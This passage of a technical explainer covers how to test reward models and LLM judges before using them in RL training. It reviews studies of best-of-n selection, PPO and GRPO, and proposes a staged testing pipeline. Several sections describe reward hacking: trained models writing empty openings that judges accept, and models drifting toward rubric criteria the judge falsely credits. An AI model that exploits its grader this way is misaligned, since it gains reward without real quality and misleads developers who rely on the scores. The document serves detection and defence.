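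Their main aim was to find a benchmark that would predict γ with less computation, and they compared 16 designs. The maths part of RewardBench explained only 3% of the variation in γ. It pairs human-written correct solutions with incorrect ones from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, and the two differ in length and style. The OpenAssistant judge got 95.1% of these pairs right, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o had rewritten the human solutions step by step. The judge's selection results show that it had almost no ability to recognize right answers.

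The designs that best predicted γ collected several right and several wrong solutions from many different models. One explained 94% of the variation in γ when a judge earned a point only for rating all three right solutions above all three wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend using γ to check a benchmark, not as a target to match as closely as possible. Designs that tracked γ better generally also predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. A design that explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation after PPO, while another design explained more than 83%. With ten judges, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so the decline may not be real. The advice is still sensible, because γ describes selection, and a benchmark that matches it perfectly can predict training only as well as γ does.

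The benchmark comparison also covered code and safety, but only with best-of-16 selection and nine judges. The encouraging results after PPO therefore come from maths alone, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

### Predicting what people prefer

Frick and colleagues used human votes to evaluate the trained models. The training pairs for every judge came from the same pool of 16 responses per prompt, written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The better response in each pair was the judge's best-of-16 pick, meaning the one with the highest judge score, and the worse response came from a random position in the judge's ranking.

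The selection test used separate prompts and responses from four other models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the project's own summary, lists the results in a table, along with each judge's agreement with human votes on hard prompts and the Arena score of the model trained on its preferences. The largest improvement was 38 points in Arena score, which means that people prefer the higher-scoring model about 55% of the time.

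| Judge | Best-of-K score (K up to 32) | Agreement with people, hard prompts (%) | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.650 | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.579 | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.573 | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.597 | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.567 | 60.6 | 1189 |
| No training (starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.566 | 62.4 | 1176 |
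| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.547 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.598 | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.574 | 59.3 | 1172 |

Across nine judges, the best-of-K score and the Arena score have a correlation of 0.59. This is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because with so few judges, unrelated scores would have a correlation of 0.58 or more about one time in twenty. The correlation falls to 0.28 without Athene-RM-70B, which was far ahead in selection and produced the best model.

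Selection scores can badly mispredict the results of training. InternLM2-20B had the second-highest selection score of the nine judges, but the model trained on its preferences did no better than the starting model. The smaller InternLM2-7B had a lower selection score, and on the programming problems it scored slightly below a rule that looks only at length, but it produced the third-best model.

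Training clearly helped with only four of the nine judges. For the other five, the trained model's 95% interval overlaps the starting model's. All nine judges had higher selection scores than the length rule, so beating that control did not guarantee that a judge would be useful in training.

Agreement with people predicted the Arena scores better, with a correlation of 0.71 on hard prompts. Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor overall. They found a higher correlation, 0.80, when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each judge was weakest. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any weak area of the judge. If so, testers should look at the smallest gain on any kind of prompt as well as the average gain.

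The study may understate how well selection predicts results after training, for two reasons. The selection scores measured correctness while the Arena scores measured preference, and the two do not always agree. The candidates also came from models other than the one being trained. Having people compare each judge's picks from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random responses would have been closer to what training used, but it would have needed many more votes. The result shows that selection for correct answers is a rough guide to what people will prefer after training, but not that selection is a worse kind of test than agreement.

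The strongest correlations are probably too high, and would likely fall with a new set of judges, because the researchers picked them out of many comparisons. They compared 25 combinations of metric and test set for correctness, and 49 of metric and prompt category for human preference. If none of these 74 were related to the Arena scores, about four would still reach a correlation of 0.58 by chance.

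The nine judges were all popular and strong, which makes prediction harder because they differ less from each other than the 113 reward models in the selection results from Malik and colleagues. Their scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training. Frick and colleagues note that training on fixed responses carries less risk of overoptimization than PPO. They think the end of the best-of-K curve, where quality fell for many judges on programming problems, could be more useful for predicting the results of higher-risk methods.

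### Good selectors that gave poor results in training

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had also written the candidates for their selection test. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which had learned directly from preference data, averaged 60.3.

When the judge came from the same family as the starting model and had learned from similar prompts, very weak judges produced worse models, but the results from the rest were hard to tell apart. Judges with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models at about the level of Tulu 3 8B DPO, and the best did better. As in the maths experiments of Kim and colleagues, large differences between judges led to small differences between trained models. A developer could use selection to rule out the weakest judges, but a lead of a few points among the decent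 ones would be a poor reason to choose one for training.

Part of this levelling off may come from the way Malik and colleagues report their results. For each judge they tried several settings and kept the best model from any point in training, much like reporting only the peak of a selection curve. This shows what a judge can achieve if training stops at the right moment, but it hides any later fall in quality. Two judges with the same best result may differ greatly in how long a model can train on their scores before its quality falls.

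The larger failure came from judges that did not match the model being trained. Judges built from Llama Instruct models instead of Tulu models included some of the highest scorers on RewardBench 2, but PPO with their scores often failed to improve the Tulu model. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Results also dropped, though by less, when a judge had been trained only on preference data assembled by Skywork and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection.

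This did not show up in the selection results. The candidates came from the same Tulu model, so the mismatch was already present when these judges picked among its responses, yet benchmark scores still matched best-of-16 results. Malik and colleagues report the same problem with other benchmarks, whose scores correlated well with selection results but weakly with PPO results.

It is unclear why the mismatch matters so much more in training. The judges' scores may differ in scale, which affects PPO but not selection, or the judges may make mistakes on responses that appear only after the model has changed. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also included only one other penalty, so some of the mismatched judges might have worked with more tuning.

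Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a new judge on data similar to that used for a high-scoring reward model, instead of using that reward model itself. They recommend starting from a model in the same family as the one the judge will be used to train. The published score was measured on a different model, so the developer should run the selection test on the new judge before using it in training.

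## Why training on the same judge can end differently, and what to test first

A judge that selects well can still be a poor source of rewards, because training uses its scores differently and keeps changing the responses it scores. A tester can check for most of the resulting problems before starting a full training run.

### Selection uses the order of scores, and training uses the gaps

Suppose four responses to a prompt have qualities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. One judge scores them 2, 5, 6 and 9, and another scores them 5.00, 5.03, 5.04 and 5.07. Both rank the responses correctly, so both pick the same response from any group. But RL algorithms raise or lower the probability of each response according to how far its score is from the average for that prompt. The best response is 3.5 points above the average with the first judge and 0.035 above it with the second, so the second judge's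 updates are a hundred times smaller.

An idealized version of RL makes the comparison with selection exact. Suppose the logarithm of each response's probability rises at a rate equal to its score minus the prompt average. Average quality then starts to rise at the rate

initial rate of improvement = r × spread of judge scores × spread of quality,

where r is the within-prompt correlation and each spread is a standard deviation among responses to one prompt. Under the normal model, the selection gain is r × spread of quality × m(n). Both need a positive r, but only the training formula contains the spread of the judge's scores.

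The formula also suggests that random error in the judge harms training less than selection. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus independent noise with the same spread as quality. The noise lowers r from 1 to 0.71 and widens the spread of scores by a factor of 1.41, so the initial rate of improvement is the same as with a perfect judge, while the selection gain is 29% lower. Real training still needs more samples when the judge is noisy, because it estimates its updates from samples. But this difference may partly explain why judges that were 30 points apart in selection produced models only about 4 points apart in the maths experiments of Kim and colleagues.

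Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved how far the two uses can diverge. In best-of-n selection, a judge that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal. In RL, the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average variance of judge scores)^(−1/3),

where the variance is among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times longer, however accurate the judge is.

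They also proved that for any starting model there is a perfectly accurate judge that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and a judge that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but trains it quickly. The accurate judge ranks responses correctly but gives nearly the same score to every response the model is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a much higher score to one good response. Because the proof treats the model as a table with a separate adjustable number for every possible response and assumes exact updates, it shows that these cases are possible, but not that they are typical.

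In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the pattern. They point out that when the scores barely differ, an update estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, which the multiplication also enlarges.

Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with the reward model ArmoRM as the reference measure. They trained five judges on different mixes of Pythia's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth judge by squeezing the reference scores together without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained a copy of Pythia on each judge.

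| Judge | Score variance on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on Pythia's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% Pythia | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% Pythia | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Squeezed reference | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
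| The reference itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed judge improved quality much more slowly than less accurate judges did. Early in training, an imperfect judge did better than the reference. With longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges and in some cases could fall.

After one pass over the prompts, the gain in quality correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six judges, so the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy also depends on the squeezed judge, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses rank the five trained judges in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects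 among those judges.

High variance in a judge's scores speeds up training but does not ensure that quality improves. In a second experiment, with four published reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but quality did not rise to match because the judge was inaccurate. The judge that gave the best result also changed with the starting model. This may explain why, in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, high-scoring judges from another model family often failed to improve the Tulu model.

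Checking the variance requires no reference marks. The tester divides each judge's scores by their standard deviation over a fixed, varied set of responses, such as answers from several models. The tester then computes the variance of these rescaled scores among the sampling model's responses to each prompt, averages it over prompts, and compares the averages between judges. Razin and colleagues give no threshold below which a judge is unusable, so this comparison is most useful for choosing between judges with similar selection gains.

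The right check depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the scores by a constant therefore has no effect, but a group whose scores differ only by noise produces updates as large as a group with real differences. Before training with GRPO, the tester should have the judge score the same responses twice. If the two scores for the same response differ as much as scores for different responses, training will mostly follow noise.

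Scores with few levels can harm training even when they are never wrong. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems with GRPO. When the reward was the share of tests a program passed, the chance that one attempt solved a CodeContests problem rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. When the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, it fell to 9.2%. In best-of-n selection, both rewards would pick a correct program whenever some candidate passes every test. In training, however, the yes-or-no reward gives no signal when every program in a group fails some test. That would explain slow progress but not a fall below the starting point, so the training settings probably contributed too.

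### How far training can move the model

Keeping the best of n responses makes any response at most n times as likely, so the KL divergence between the picks and ordinary responses stays below log n, while training has no such limit. Stiennon and colleagues trained RL models that reached 14 and 18 nats, and selection would need n of about 3 million and 180 million to match those divergences. RL improves responses less per nat than selection does, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in quality.

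In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs that draw pictures from a description. The reward was a vision model's rating of how well the picture matched the description. They estimated that best-of-n selection from an early checkpoint, at step 30, would need between one million and one hundred million samples to match best-of-n selection from later checkpoints.

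That estimate needs some caution because Chen and colleagues got it by extending a straight line far beyond the values of n they sampled. They also measured success by the training reward, so the result shows how far RL raised the judge's score. Quality also improved. When another model answered questions about the pictures, the trained model's pictures scored 0.596 and the original model's 0.325.

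For maths, earlier work cited in the same paper put the crossover at only 100 to 1,000 samples. Bagirov and colleagues found something similar in programming. Training with the graded reward made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, and the model's responses became less varied. On such tasks, training mainly makes the model more likely to write answers it could already find, so a selection test with a few hundred candidates covers most of the good responses that training will favour, but not necessarily the bad responses that the judge overrates.

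A tester can use judge scores to check whether a training run is still within the range that the selection test covered. The test gives the average judge score of the picks at each n, and the same judge can score ordinary responses from the partly trained model. The n at which the two averages match is the run's equivalent n. Suppose the selection curve goes up to n = 1,024, where the picks score about 3.2 standard deviations above the original average. If the trained model's ordinary responses average 2.3 standard deviations above it, the equivalent n is about 64, and the selection curve shows roughly what quality to expect. If they average 4, the run has gone beyond the scores that the selection test covered.

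### Exploits too rare to sample

A flaw that appears in one response in a million has about a 3% chance of appearing among 32,000 sampled responses. A tester would need about 3 million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An RL run may not draw that many either, so it is not obvious how training could find the flaw.

Training can produce responses that best-of-n would almost never sample, for example by reinforcing their parts separately. Suppose the judge greatly overrates responses that combine three habits, each of which appears independently in one response in a hundred. Only about one response in a million combines all three. But 32,000 responses contain about 320 examples of each habit, and if each habit alone earns a slightly higher score, training reinforces all three. Once each appears in half of all responses, still independently, one response in eight combines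 them. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so the combination stays at one in a million.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. A prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a known correct answer and rewarded matches. Responses from the model being trained shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from its starting point surged. The model was writing only an opening phrase, with no reasoning or answer, and the judge kept marking it correct.

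The researchers then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges, on questions from five test sets. The kappa column in the table measures how well each judge agrees with human marks on 500 ordinary responses, after allowing for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Kappa with human marks | Empty responses accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 66.8 |
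| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 80.6 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Measuring the judge's agreement with people did not reveal the problem, because the 500 responses were ordinary attempts to answer the question. A selection test would also miss it if the starting model seldom wrote empty responses.

The tester adds responses that are certainly bad to each prompt's candidates, instead of waiting for the sampling model to produce them. Examples are an empty response, an answer that stops after its first sentence, and a fluent answer to a different question. Ten planted responses for each of 500 prompts take 5,000 judge calls. A good judge will nearly always rank the planted responses below the sampling model's average response.

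If the judge fails, the remedy depends on the flaw. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B, in the last row of the table, on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 truncated responses marked as wrong. It rejected the test phrases, which did not appear in the added data, and its agreement with people stayed high. Asking a judge to reason first and taking a vote over five verdicts did not reliably help, and on the school arithmetic problems it made the 72-billion-parameter judge worse. Removing the question from that judge's prompt, so that it only compared the response with the known answer, cut its acceptance of empty responses on those problems from 88% to zero. These results all concern one known family of exploits, and planting exploits can only expose flaws someone has thought of.

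### Errors that build up as the responses change

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The difference between bias and noise matters more in training than in selection. Noise pushes the model in different directions and largely cancels over many updates. A bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes the model the same way at every update, so its responses gradually gain more of whatever the judge overrates.

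Two studies followed this process with prompted judges. In both, each prompt had its own rubric, the judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the responses every 20 steps as a reference.

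| Run | Judge | Peak quality | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | GPT-4o-mini | Step 200 | Lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | GPT-OSS-120B | No peak | Still rising at the last checkpoint |
| Yang and colleagues, medical, 8B model | GPT-4o-mini | 31.2%, near step 240 | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science, 8B model | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5%, near step 200 | 50.4% on average over steps 400–600 |

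With GPT-4o-mini, the judge's score kept rising after quality had peaked. A reference that was merely too strict would lower the whole quality curve, but would not make it fall while the judge's score rose. Yang and colleagues concede that the reference could have errors that change as the model changes, so they also looked at the responses, which had become less varied and more like templates.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the new reward came from the judge's mistakes. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted those that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these false credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked only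 about 10% of medical criteria as met. That is a share of all criteria rather than of new credits, but the contrast shows how training can concentrate on a judge's mistakes.

Their results also give selection tests some support. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made almost the same kinds of mistake, and these hardly changed during training. For example, about a third of the false credits went to responses that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A tester who read the worst picks from a large-n selection test would probably have seen the same kinds of mistake before training made them more common. The collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that this doesn't always hold.

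Training updates one model on all the prompts, so a bad habit learned on one prompt can also spread to the rest. Many rubrics share general criteria, such as clear organization, and Yang and colleagues argue that if the model finds a superficial way to satisfy one, training reinforces it on every prompt at once. They tried leaving out a random portion of the criteria at each step. On the science questions, quality fell from its peak by 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria left out, and 16.4 points with 50% left out. Peak quality was about the same, so leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

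A single average can hide these effects, so the tester should compare quality for each kind of prompt separately, before and after some training, and include kinds not used in training.

### Six stages and when to stop

The checks can be ordered so that tests needing little compute rule out weak judges before a long training run. Separate studies support the individual stages, but none of them tested the whole sequence.

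| Stage | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at small n | A judge that cannot rank the model's responses, or only follows length | Rare flaws, small score gaps |
| Curve at large n, with planted responses | Flaws in about one response in 10,000 or more, and known exploits | Rarer flaws that nobody planted |
| Variance check | Slow or noisy training | Training in the wrong direction |
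| Selection on a tuned model | Errors on slightly changed responses, effects between prompts | Small score gaps, effects of long training |
| Short RL pilot | Problems with score gaps or settings, an early peak in quality | Exploits that appear later |
| Full run, with quality tracked | Any fall that the reference can detect | Errors that the judge and the reference share |

Sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts are enough for a first measurement of the small-n gain. If the candidates have headroom but the judge's gain over a random pick is not clearly above zero, the judge should be rejected at this stage. Without a positive within-prompt correlation between its scores and quality, there is no reason to expect training to improve quality at the start. A small but clear gain is enough to continue, because training averages out some of the noise that hurts selection. A judge whose gain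 disappears among candidates of similar length should also be rejected, since training on it would mostly produce longer responses.

Passing this stage does not guarantee useful training, as Frick and colleagues showed. There is encouraging but limited evidence that an early check can rank judges correctly. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Training with GPT-OSS-120B then produced the better model. However, this comparison covered only two judges and measured their agreement with the panel, not their performance in best-of-n selection.

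The large-n curve uses at least 64 responses per prompt. With 500 prompts and 64 responses each, the pool holds 32,000 responses and has a 96% chance of containing a flaw that occurs once in 10,000. One flawed pick among 500 hardly changes the average, so someone has to read the picks with the worst reference marks. If quality at the largest n is clearly below its peak, or the judge accepts planted responses, the team should repair or replace the judge before training.

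If the team goes ahead with a judge whose curve falls, it should record the judge score at which quality peaked. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that judge score is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing selection with RL, but only an approximate one. The recorded score is therefore not a reliable stopping point, but the team should watch quality closely once training passes it.

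The variance check can use scores from the earlier stages. The clearest reason to stop would be that repeated scores of one response vary as much as scores of different responses. Another would be that, in most groups of the size used in training, every response gets the same score. If the variance is low but neither problem appears, that is a reason to prefer another judge with a similar gain.

Next, the tester repeats the selection test on a model that has already moved in the direction the judge favours. This takes four steps.

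1. Draw 16 responses to each of several thousand training prompts, and keep the judge's picks.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the sampling model on the picks, and another copy on randomly chosen responses.
3. Draw new responses from both copies to the 500 test prompts, and mark them with the reference.
4. Compute the judge's selection curve on the responses from the copy tuned on picks.

The copy tuned on random responses shows how much fine-tuning alone changes quality. The judge should not be used for further training if the other copy has a higher judge score but no better quality, or if using the judge to select among that copy's responses no longer improves quality.

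Further rounds of fine-tuning on the judge's picks test it under stronger selection. If fine-tuning reproduced the picks exactly, each round of best-of-16 could make a response up to 16 times as likely, and three rounds up to 4,096 times. Three rounds take 48 responses per training prompt, while a single round of best-of-4,096 takes 4,096. The judge also scores the changed responses at every round, as it would in RL. But fine-tuning on picks uses only the order of the scores, so it can't reveal a problem with the size of the gaps between them.

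The RL pilot does use the gaps, and its most important setting is its length. In the GPT-4o-mini runs in the earlier table, quality peaked between steps 200 and 240, so a 100-step pilot would have ended while quality was still rising. Step counts don't carry over between set-ups, because they depend on the learning rate and the number of responses per step. A better rule is to continue until the judge's score reaches the level the team expects from the full run. The team should stop earlier if quality falls on three successive checks while the judge's score rises. In that case, the team has to improve the judge or accept a shorter run.

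Tracking quality can be a large part of the pilot's cost. Marking one response to each of 1,000 prompts every 20 steps, over 600 steps, takes 30,000 reference calls. Yang and colleagues paid at least 20 times as much per token for their reference as for the training judge, so at their prices those calls would cost at least as much as 600,000 calls to the judge. With fewer prompts, a small decline is hard to see. If quality varies by 25 points between prompts, an average over 300 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the decline on medical questions was only about 3 points. Using the same prompts at every check reduces this noise.

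For judges with rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge calls. They add the rubric to the model's prompt, draw ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and compute the probability the same model gives those responses with and without the rubric. The difference in average log probability per token measures how closely the model's ordinary responses resemble those it writes with the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in reference quality, while the judge's score peaked at or near the end. An error of 100 steps is large when quality peaks at step 200, so the signal is better for deciding when to run a reference check than for replacing one.

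The full run needs the same tracking, with saved checkpoints so that the team can return to the one with the best quality. Response length and KL divergence are easy to record, and both changed sharply in the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe. The variance check also needs repeating. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that late in training the responses to a prompt become more alike and a reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. A judge that separated the starting model's responses well may therefore no longer do so.

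The reference should not use the same rubric as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while models grading without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. A run can therefore pass every check against the rubric and still produce a worse model. Before releasing a checkpoint, the team should have people, or a strong model without the rubric, compare its responses with the original model's.
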